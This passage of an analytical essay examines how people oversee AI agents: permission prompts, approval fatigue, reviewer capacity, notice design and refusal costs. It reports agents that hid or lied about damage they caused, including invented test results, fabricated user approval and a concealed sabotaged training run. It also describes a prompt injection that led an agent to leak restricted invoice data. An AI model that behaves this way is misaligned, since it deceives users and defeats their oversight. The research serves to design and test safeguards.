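where q is again the catch rate and f the false-veto rate. A refusal rate of 3 percent could come from perfectly attentive users (q = 1, f = 0) who face an unwanted action in 3 percent of prompts. It could equally come from users who catch only 15 percent of unwanted actions when 20 percent of prompts are bad. The approval rate alone cannot tell these two groups apart, and in the first of them nobody is tired.

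Users who approve nearly every command from Claude Code still reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them for a whole task. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and concerns things the user has opinions about. Rejecting it is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one. A command such as listing the files in a folder gives the user little to disagree with. The gap between 39 and 3 percent therefore reflects both a difference in attention and a difference in how often users have something to object to.

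Measuring attention separately requires knowing which prompts deserve a refusal. For this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

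Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both together would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6 percent.

Testers also blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one planted command, so this decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who rushed. Still, the app-store experiment gives reason to expect such a decline.

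It is less clear how far the 13.6 percent applies to real users. The testers would have lost nothing if a command had wiped out the project they were working on, and stopping to think made a paid task take longer. Research on browser warnings had the same problem. Laboratory participants clicked through Firefox's certificate warning 55 to 80 percent of the time, while people using their own browsers clicked through a similar version 33 percent of the time. When researchers asked laboratory participants for their reasons, 46 percent said they had felt safe there or had wanted to finish the task.

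That gap gives a rough idea of how much the artificial setting might matter. People heeded the Firefox warning between one and a half and three times as often in ordinary use, though changes in its wording explain some of the difference. Tripling the testers' catch rate would raise it to about 41 percent, still less than half the automated check's rate. That would be close to the lower results in the permission-policy experiment, whose participants stopped between 33 and 60 percent of overreaching actions. The true figure for engineers working on their own code could well lie in that range, and it probably isn't near 89 percent.

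Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and every comparison there favours auto mode or ends in a tie. This is a reason to examine the choice of test, though not to doubt the counts. The planted commands were clearly dangerous from their text, which suits a check that reads text. A command to cancel a restaurant booking, by contrast, would not reveal that one of the guests is leaving the country. Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier post, where it reported that auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. It said that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

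Anthropic also studied real users, and the results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. Such harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users were risking their own work. However, they had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was more dangerous. The comparison also excludes sessions that were not flagged.

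The clearest evidence of fatigue may be that users disable the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to cover almost anything. A rule that allows any Python script, for example, in practice allows whatever a Python script can do. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. These choices are deliberate, and many may be reasonable for someone working on a disposable copy of a project. But they reduce P(sees) to zero for the actions they cover, so developers can't count on the prompt as a safeguard for those actions.

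### Whether attention moves elsewhere

People who stop reading prompts may start supervising the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) supports this more hopeful reading. New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

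Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, beginners check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a rising approval rate does not mean that oversight is disappearing, and requiring approval for every action would mostly add friction.

Part of the rise in interruptions follows from the switch itself. A user who approves each step can object at the prompt. Without prompts, the user can object during the work only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if the user paid less attention overall. Finding out whether attention had moved or shrunk would require counting refusals and interruptions together for the same people over time. There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that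 need more guidance, and the default settings steer beginners towards approving each action. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was using the agent about five times a day and may have been unusual from the start.

The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that 32 percent, the largest share, supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a harmful action was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. People mostly interrupt to get the work done properly. This is supervision, but it does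 not show that they would catch one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

Users who no longer check an agent's actions beforehand may shift some of their attention to the finished work, but it would be rash to assume that they do. Programmers usually submit changes as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the project. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 pull requests by agents that larger projects accepted in May and early June 2026. In 44.3 percent of them, no human had acted as reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. The sample is small, and a programmer may have read the code without leaving a trace there.

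The most plausible reading is that users shift their attention to where it improves the work, such as the plan, the direction of the task and sometimes the result. Because attention is limited, this is sensible for many purposes, but it protects the user much less against a single step that does immediate damage. Someone who interrupts whenever the agent seems to be heading the wrong way can prevent an afternoon of wasted effort, but will probably not be looking when it cancels the dinner.

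### Why asking more often can catch less

If attention runs out, a developer has to decide which actions are worth spending it on. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this choice with a simulation. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without asking. The rest go to a human reviewer, which Turan calls escalation. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance that they stop a dangerous action, depends on the number ℓ of actions they have already reviewed:

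r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do while catching every dangerous action. After that, the share they catch falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 80 percent at the 35th, 50 percent at the 50th, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

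Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions of the kind coding agents take, chosen to be hard to judge. The 83 he labelled as needing approval or blocking count as dangerous. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or the reviewer misses it.

| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
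| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything does worse because reviewing harmless actions makes the reviewer less reliable before some of the dangerous ones arrive. If C = 25 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer's reliability averages 0.48 over 125 reviews, so they stop about 40 of the 83 dangerous actions. If the guard lets the 45 lowest-scoring actions run, the reviewer sees only 80, and their average reliability rises to 0.645. They then stop at least as many dangerous actions as before if at least 63 of the 80 are dangerous, which means the guard can let through no more than 20. A guard that picked 45 actions at random would let through about 30, so the guard can make many mistakes and still help, but it has to do clearly better than chance. Turan's result of 42 percent against 57 uses the actual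 scores and order of the actions, and the gap is wider than in this even-spread version.

This is all simulated, and Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody fitted the formula to data from real people. Turan claims only the shape of the curve, in which danger falls and then rises as the guard escalates more.

Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the catch rates in Turan's formula are far too optimistic. Turan's reviewer starts out catching everything and never falls below 20 percent, whereas the testers started at about 17 percent and fell to about 5. Multiplying every value of r by 0.17 brings the formula closer to the testers' results. The best share to escalate stays at 64 percent, because every policy's catches shrink in the same proportion, but about 90 percent of the danger now gets through at that setting and 93 percent with full escalation.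 When reviewers catch so little even when fresh, cutting the number of prompts hardly matters. The developer would first have to find a way of asking that people respond to, or use something other than a person to catch the danger.

In another respect the simulation probably understates the case for asking less, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, while most actions in ordinary use are safe. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, only a few of them dangerous, to a reviewer with C = 25. The reviewer's average reliability is 0.24 if they see all 1,000, and 0.87 if a filter selects 50. Filtering then catches more of the dangerous actions as long as the 50 include more than about 27 percent of them. A reviewer who took breaks would do better than 0.24 on the full thousand, since attention partly recovers with rest, which the formula doesn't account for.

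No filter can settle what counts as dangerous for a particular user. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people may differ less or more than these characters, but an assistant deciding which cancellations to ask about has the same problem, because one user may want to see a message that another considers a pointless interruption.

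### What overseeing does to the overseer

In Turan's model, a reviewer who starts again the next morning has fully recovered. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that some of the damage lasts. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task and the less they know about its current state, yet the operator is still supposed to take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to users of agents, who have to pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of plans and commands, and judge each request as an expert would. When that becomes too much, they take short cuts. Experienced developers, for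 instance, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code which passes its tests is correct. Meanwhile they write less code themselves and become less able to spot what the short cuts miss.

They also describe how agents could make matters worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system did well and train later versions on it. A tired user approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If those approvals count as successes, training will favour confident summaries that leave out awkward details, which make careless approval even easier. This can happen without any developer intending it, because the data don't distinguish careful approvals from careless ones.

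There is good evidence for approval fatigue within a session, but much less for lasting loss of skill among people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on related cases, such as older forms of automation, early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of becoming less familiar with their code. They present the training loop as a possibility. The February figures on experienced users are also hard to reconcile with a simple decline in skill, since we would not expect people who had lost the ability to supervise to interrupt more and supply technical corrections.

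They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as users learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan already under way. This distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They answer that explanations help only users who have the energy and knowledge to check them, and long use of agents may take away both.

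If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skill loss, it needs a different remedy from tiredness. Sleep or a shorter queue can restore some of a reviewer's attention, but neither will restore knowledge the reviewer no longer uses. They recommend regularly doing the work without the agent to address skill loss. The same could happen outside programming. A user who has let an assistant manage their calendar for a year may read a notice about Thursday's dinner in full but no longer know who was coming.

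## Whether the notice tells the user what matters

A user can read a whole notice and still be unable to judge the action. "I am cancelling your Thursday booking to free the slot" is true, but it doesn't mention the deposit or the four guests. In the formula for the catch rate, this user counts as having seen the notice but not understood it, because understanding means knowing enough about the action to tell whether they want it.

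A truthful notice can still fail to tell the user what matters. The agent may name a command without saying what the command will do, describe a single step when the harm comes from the whole sequence, or leave out an assumption it has made.

### Commands and their effects

Coding agents usually ask for approval by displaying the next command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. The others described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause damage.

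User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, so no wording could have helped. In 31, the approval prompt didn't usefully describe what the command would do. A few reports belong to both groups.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement, and then searched the file for the old and new words. The script would change one word in one file, but the user had to work that out from the code. The prompt also let the user stop Codex from asking again about that editing command, but didn't show which other files this might expose.

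A short command can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A standard command to build a project may run code from a malicious package that reads the user's login key and changes their system settings. A programmer who understands every word of that prompt would probably still approve it. Users also can't protect themselves by watching for dangerous words, because an agent can delete a file with "rm", "unlink", a line of Python and many other commands.

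The 31 reports do not show how common bad prompts are. People write reports when something goes wrong, so nobody would report a clear prompt that led someone to refuse in time. But Zhong and colleagues think that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything automatically. If so, poor wording also played a part in some of the 80 other cases, though the reports cannot show how many of those users would have kept reading better prompts.

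It is hard to write a better prompt when neither the agent nor the user knows what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the agent run the command but holds back the changes until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of files the agent has modified, deleted or renamed. YoloFS asks before allowing access that can't be undone, such as reading a login key, and names the file. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect the changes noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, leaving the user to spot them in the list.

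This works for files because a computer can hold back a change to a file, which it can't do with an email to a restaurant. For a booking, the assistant has to find out the effects in advance from the restaurant's cancellation terms, which is usually easier than predicting what a script will do.

### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Sometimes the user needs to know what happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the external auditor may have "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed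 to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep from the auditor.

Showing the full history would solve this only for a user patient enough to trace the file back through it. Hossain and colleagues designed an alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a short statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement. The ledger leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

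The information comes from a record of what the agent did, and not from the agent's own description. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading files z₁ to zₖ, the software assumes that anything in those files may have ended up in the new one. If L(z) is the set of sources that a file z may derive from, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

This rule makes it hard to lose track of sensitive data, but it is broad. An agent has to read the raw rows to calculate the totals, so even an acceptable summary has the raw rows among its sources. The user therefore needs to know both that the agent used the rows and what it did with them.

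Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The chronological log and the ledger contained the same facts, arranged differently.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
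| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description, and the share of comprehension questions answered correctly rose from 57 to 77 percent. Arranging the same facts around the consequence raised comprehension to 82 percent and lowered unsafe approvals by about another 8 points. After adjustment, the 95 percent interval for that last difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have had no effect on them.

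These volunteers saw every request and lost nothing by refusing, so the share of unsafe requests they refused is a rough estimate of how many users understand a notice once they have seen it. They refused 45 percent with the short description and 76 percent with the ledger. If each of the other four probabilities in the catch rate is 0.9, the catch rate is about 0.30 with the short description and 0.50 with the ledger. Both are below the 0.55 at which the veto in the dinner example starts to be worth having.

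The volunteers also refused more legitimate requests when they had more information, with a false-veto rate of 8.3 percent for the short description and 14.2 percent for the ledger. This matters a good deal when unsafe actions are rare. In the version of the dinner example where the −200 outcome happens once in a hundred times, a user who refused at these rates would gain 0.08 per action from the short description and 0.11 from the ledger, not counting the extra 17 seconds. An assistant that showed the ledger before every harmless calendar change would probably waste more of the user's time than it saved. People who rarely meet an unsafe request may also pay less attention than these volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

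Hossain and colleagues warn that a user may approve an action because its summary is wrong but sounds certain. In a separate test, the monitor behind the ledger flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it had too little evidence to decide on the other six. With incomplete records of the agent's actions, it caught only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. A user who would have found the problem in the log might not look there if the summary mentions nothing unusual. Hossain and colleagues therefore want summaries to link every statement to its evidence and show every gap in the record. They also propose showing people deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they notice, which would be a much harder test of the design.

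A summary can also be too short. For violations involving a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. One sentence may be enough to explain that a file contains raw rows, but not how information passed through four files and a shared folder.

### What the agent has assumed

Even a complete history of the agent's actions leaves out what the agent took for granted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the linguistic idea of presupposition. A user who says "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that there is exactly one such reservation. In conversation, people normally accept a presupposition unless somebody objects. An agent can instead learn that the presupposition is false from a search result that displays one reservation but reports two matches.

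Zhao and colleagues call an action licensed if every claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- The agent has seen that the claim holds, for example because a complete list contains only one reservation.
- The user has answered a question about it, for example by naming the reservation to cancel.
- The agent has disclosed the claim while the user can still undo the action.

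More formally, let σ be the set of possible situations that fit everything the agent has observed, and let φ be the set of situations in which a claim is true. Let Q be the claims that the agent has raised with the user as open questions, V the claims that the user has confirmed or told the agent to act on anyway, and D the claims that the agent has disclosed in time. The action is licensed if, for every claim φ behind it,

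σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D.

An assistant that cancels the user's Thursday dinner assumes, among other things, that the guests can come another time. It cannot see this in the calendar and has not asked. The assistant may cancel and tell the user what it assumed if the restaurant will hold the table until the next morning, but telling the user afterwards does not justify cancelling if the restaurant will give the table away at once.

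The standard requires the agent to check or ask, however unlikely a problem is, whereas in models that penalize questions, an agent should sometimes take a small risk without asking. The standard is more convincing as a guide to what a notice should contain, because an agent that has already decided to interrupt the user may as well mention the claim it is least sure of.

Disclosure is the most important condition for announcements without a veto, because the user learns of the assumption but the agent doesn't wait. Zhao and colleagues tested disclosure by telling 13 agents that an action could be undone at any time and giving them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back when the action was permanent now acted more often. In tasks that named another record first, for example, the share of runs in which they acted rose by 21 to 44 percentage points for four of them. But of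 the 12 agents that acted after a search had reported a second match, 11 told the user about that match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The test was generous, since any mention of another match in the final message counted.

The agents had become readier to act but no more open about what they did. A developer who adds an undo function and relies on announcements to tell users when to use it may therefore end up with more mistaken actions that users don't know to undo. Agents also disclosed things too late. When cancelling was permanent, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63 percent of the runs in which it had cancelled one.

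The newest models in the paper, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, were not tested with the restore tool. In the main experiment, where the action was permanent, 23 of 36 earlier agents acted in more than half of their runs when a search displayed one record but reported two. The newest models looked up the second record every time and never acted. In one run, Opus 5.5 wrote, "I haven't cancelled anything yet because there are two active reservations", asked which one to cancel, and pointed out that cancelling was permanent.

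The same models acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs when the search returned only the first of two matches and gave no sign that there were more. With a note that other records might match, they acted in 3 to 14 percent. An agent can't disclose an assumption that it has no reason to notice. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if everything the agent can look up is the same whether there is one record or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. Better instructions would make it more cautious in both cases or in neither, so the remedy is a search tool that reports all matches.

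In a simulated online shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one asking for help. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. One agent began with "I found your account, Yara", which would have reassured most customers. For Yara to catch the mistake, the notice would have needed to include a detail that differed between the accounts, such as the street.

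But more detail can expose another customer's information. In one version, the agent received both customers' addresses with the house numbers partly hidden, and it read out the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where the streets differed. A safer version asked for the customer's street first and returned an account only if the street matched. The agent also needs to ask a question whose answer shows which account is the right one. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten followed an answer that could not distinguish the accounts, and none followed an answer that could.

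### Whether agents report their own unwanted actions

A notice after the event depends on the agent recognising that it has done something unwanted and admitting it. In the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases, apologised in 21 percent and lied in 11 percent, for example by inventing test results. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. These figures probably overstate how often agents keep quiet, because an agent that quickly admits the damage may leave the user with nothing to report.

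Anthropic measured this under more controlled conditions before releasing Claude Mythos 5. The model's June 2026 system card describes problems whose answers the model could find in places it wasn't supposed to use. When asked in a follow-up message whether they had seen the answers, Claude models admitted it in the great majority of cases. Only Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 volunteered it without being instructed to. Even when instructed to report leaked answers, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25 percent of the episodes in which it had seen them. Describing the use of such answers as "cheating" made every Claude model less likely to mention it.

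Another test in the card is closer to what a user of a coding agent would see. Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session with obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass or design decisions that nobody had approved, and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models misled the reader more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so slightly more often than Opus 4.8 and far less often than the others. Anthropic had picked sessions in which the original model gave a misleading summary, so the test was harder than ordinary work. But the records were shorter than those of real sessions with similar failures, which may have made the test easier.

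OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report, called a "confession", after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the answer's score.

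This gives the model a reason to be honest even when it has cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a programming task that the model has a 10 percent chance of solving and a 50 percent chance of faking. Faking earns more reward on average, but the model can then easily prove that it faked the result. As long as an honest report convinces the scorer more than half the time, it earns more than another lie.

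In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess is higher. It would be 8.8 percent if the model misbehaved half the time, and 22 percent if it misbehaved a fifth of the time. OpenAI found that nearly all the misses came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. That is encouraging about the model's honesty, but an unreported mistake harms the user just as much when it comes from confusion.

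Confessions can also omit what the user needs to know. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and never mention what they did not think to ask about. If the user gave no instruction about dinners, an assistant that cancelled one could truthfully report that it had followed every instruction. It would have to disclose its assumption about the guests under uncertainties and judgement calls, and would do so only if it saw the assumption as one.

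Later results are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim that unfinished work was done. It was broadly similar to other recent models on other measures of misleading the user, including leaving out important facts and failing to disclose its own bad behaviour. While monitoring its own staff's sessions, Anthropic also found a case in which the software required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model quoted a request for the deletion that the user had never written. Such cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Even so, software that requires a user's approval should get it directly from the user.

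Agents are generally better at admitting something when asked than at volunteering it. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes a similar pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sabotaged a training run and disclosed it only when questioned directly. Several other models disclosed their unauthorised changes. A developer can therefore have the agent answer fixed questions for each notice, including what it has assumed, instead of letting it choose what to mention.

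### Rewriting the notice

The assistant's original message was "I am cancelling your Thursday booking to free the slot." Suppose that the restaurant keeps deposits, has a waiting list, and emails everyone in the party about a cancellation. A better notice would be:

> Shall I cancel Thursday's 7 pm dinner so that you can take the client call? The restaurant would keep your £40 deposit and email your four guests. I am assuming your guests could come another week, but I have found nothing that confirms it. I can't undo the cancellation, because the restaurant has a waiting list for that evening. The client needs a time by 3 pm, so if you haven't answered by then, I will keep the dinner.

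The second sentence gives the effects and the people affected. The deposit and the emails are described in the restaurant's terms, which the assistant has to read before it writes the notice. The software can take the restaurant, date and number of guests directly from the cancellation request, which prevents the assistant from describing one booking and cancelling another.

The notice is now a question because the assistant can't undo the cancellation, so disclosing the assumption would not be enough under Zhao and colleagues' standard. If the restaurant agreed to hold the table until noon on Wednesday, the assistant could cancel first, state the same assumption, and tell the user they have until then to get the table back.

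The new version has 79 words and takes about 19 seconds to read, compared with two or three seconds for the original. A user who received 200 such notices a day would need more than an hour to read them, so they make sense only for actions that could do real harm. The most useful sentence is the one about the guests. The assistant doesn't know that one of them is leaving the country on Friday, but the user does, and will see at once that the dinner can't wait a week.

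## What it costs the user to refuse

A user who reads that notice and remembers that one of the guests is leaving on Friday still has to decide whether to keep the dinner. The decision depends on the fallback, which is what the user is left with after refusing. Keeping the dinner is easy if the assistant will then offer the client another time, and much harder if it will abandon the week's schedule.

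The earlier calculations for the dinner counted a refusal as worth zero. Suppose instead that the user loses k by refusing. Even a user who never makes a mistake then gets 9 − 0.1k on average with a veto, because one time in ten they have to refuse to stop the cancellation. At k = 90 the average is zero, and the user would do just as well to keep the agent away from bookings. At k = 200 refusing is as bad as losing the dinner, and the average is −11, the same as with a bare announcement.

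### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much the fallback matters when only one side can make proposals. Their typical case is an American school district where an official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. The official wants as large a budget as possible and knows what the voters want. If they vote no, the fallback is a budget fixed by law. The voters cannot propose their own figure or wait for a better offer.

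A voter whose ideal budget is $10 million, and who dislikes overspending as much as underspending, will accept anything up to $20 million if the legal fallback is no money at all, because $20 million and zero are equally far from the ideal. If the fallback is $9 million, the same voter will accept nothing above $11 million. A setter who knows this asks for the most the voter will accept, which leaves the voter no better off than after a refusal.

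In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one. If it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them would rather reduce. Romer and Rosenthal also predicted, but had not yet tested, a similar effect in Oregon, where each school district's fallback depended on its spending in 1916. Districts that started from a high figure should spend less today than similar districts where a no vote means little or no money.

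A poor fallback lets an agent's honest mistakes through, even when the agent, like an assistant rearranging a calendar, isn't bargaining for a larger budget. This is because the range of proposals a user will accept depends on the user's wishes and the fallback, not on the agent's motives. Suppose a well-meaning agent's proposals are equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 12 units away from what the user wants. Without a veto, the user ends up 6 units away on average. With a veto and a fallback 10 units away, the user refuses one proposal in six, and the average distance falls only to 5.8. With a fallback 1 unit away, the user refuses eleven in twelve, and the average falls to just under 1. A selfish agent would do more damage than a well-meaning one because it would aim for the edge of the acceptable range every time.

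In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the official can't change it. An agent's user is worse off in this respect, because the developer decides what happens after a refusal and the agent's own earlier steps can change it. An assistant that tells the client "Thursday evening should work" before asking the user about the dinner has made it harder for the user to refuse, probably without anyone intending it. On the other hand, an agent can come back with a better proposal after a refusal, whereas the model allows only one vote.

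A bad fallback also makes approvals misleading. One user may approve the dinner cancellation only to avoid starting the schedule again, while another is glad to skip dinner, but the software logs the same "yes" for both. A developer who looks only at approvals will probably count both users as satisfied.

### One extra click

Consent banners show that a little extra effort is enough to change people's answers. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected the designs of consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites. Half of the sites had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only 12.6 percent made it as easy to reach as the accept button. Most of the rest put it one page further in.

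They then tested the effect of the extra page on forty people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into the websites they normally visited. Each person responded to eight designs, four times per design. When the first page offered only "accept all" and rejecting took a further click, the share of pop-ups that people accepted rose by 22.0 percentage points for a box that blocked the website and 23.1 points for a banner that did not.

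The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many were recruited through a computer science department's mailing list, so they should have been better than most at finding the other page. They had also been told how the pop-ups worked. Even so, some said the pop-up had "forced them to accept". Some people presumably knew they could refuse but didn't think it was worth the click, while others didn't realise they could. The veto goes unused in both cases, but a clearer label would help only the people who missed the option, while putting both buttons side by side would help everyone.

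Some participants gave a different reason for accepting more than they would have liked. They did not know what would happen if they refused, and one did not want to risk the website not working. Nobody had told them that refusing would break anything.

A refusal can also take effort after the user has made it. In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) examined consent notices on 300 news and magazine sites by hand. When a visitor to the site of the Norwegian broadcaster TV2 opted out of all tracking, another message explained that advertising pays for the content and asked them to reconsider. Other sites offered no way to refuse and only told visitors that they were collecting data, much as an agent might announce an action and carry on. Soe and colleagues class these notices as "forced action".

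A developer could easily build the same asymmetry into an agent by accident. Suppose "yes" takes one keystroke and "no" opens an empty box where the user must type what to do instead. The developer may have meant the box to be helpful, and it does help users who have a clear alternative in mind. But users who only know that they don't want the action have to write something before they can get back to work.

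### Paying or consenting

The other way to discourage refusal is to take something away from people who refuse. Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent counts only if it is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Nouwens and colleagues explain that, under regulators' guidance, people must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and without getting a worse service.

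A person with no alternative hasn't consented freely, but it is harder to say whether an alternative that costs money is good enough. In November 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began offering its European users a choice between consenting to personalised advertising and paying a monthly fee for a version without ads, so a user who refused tracking had to pay or leave.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, responded with an opinion on such models. According to PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*, the Board says that a fee should not be so high that it pushes people into consenting, that people who refuse should not suffer consequences such as exclusion from the service, and that companies must consider their power over users. It also asks for specific choices rather than a single choice covering everything.

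In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, the decision covers March to November 2024, when users could only consent or pay. The Commission objected that Meta had offered no otherwise equivalent version that used less personal data. In terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the Commission wanted a fallback much closer to what the user already had.

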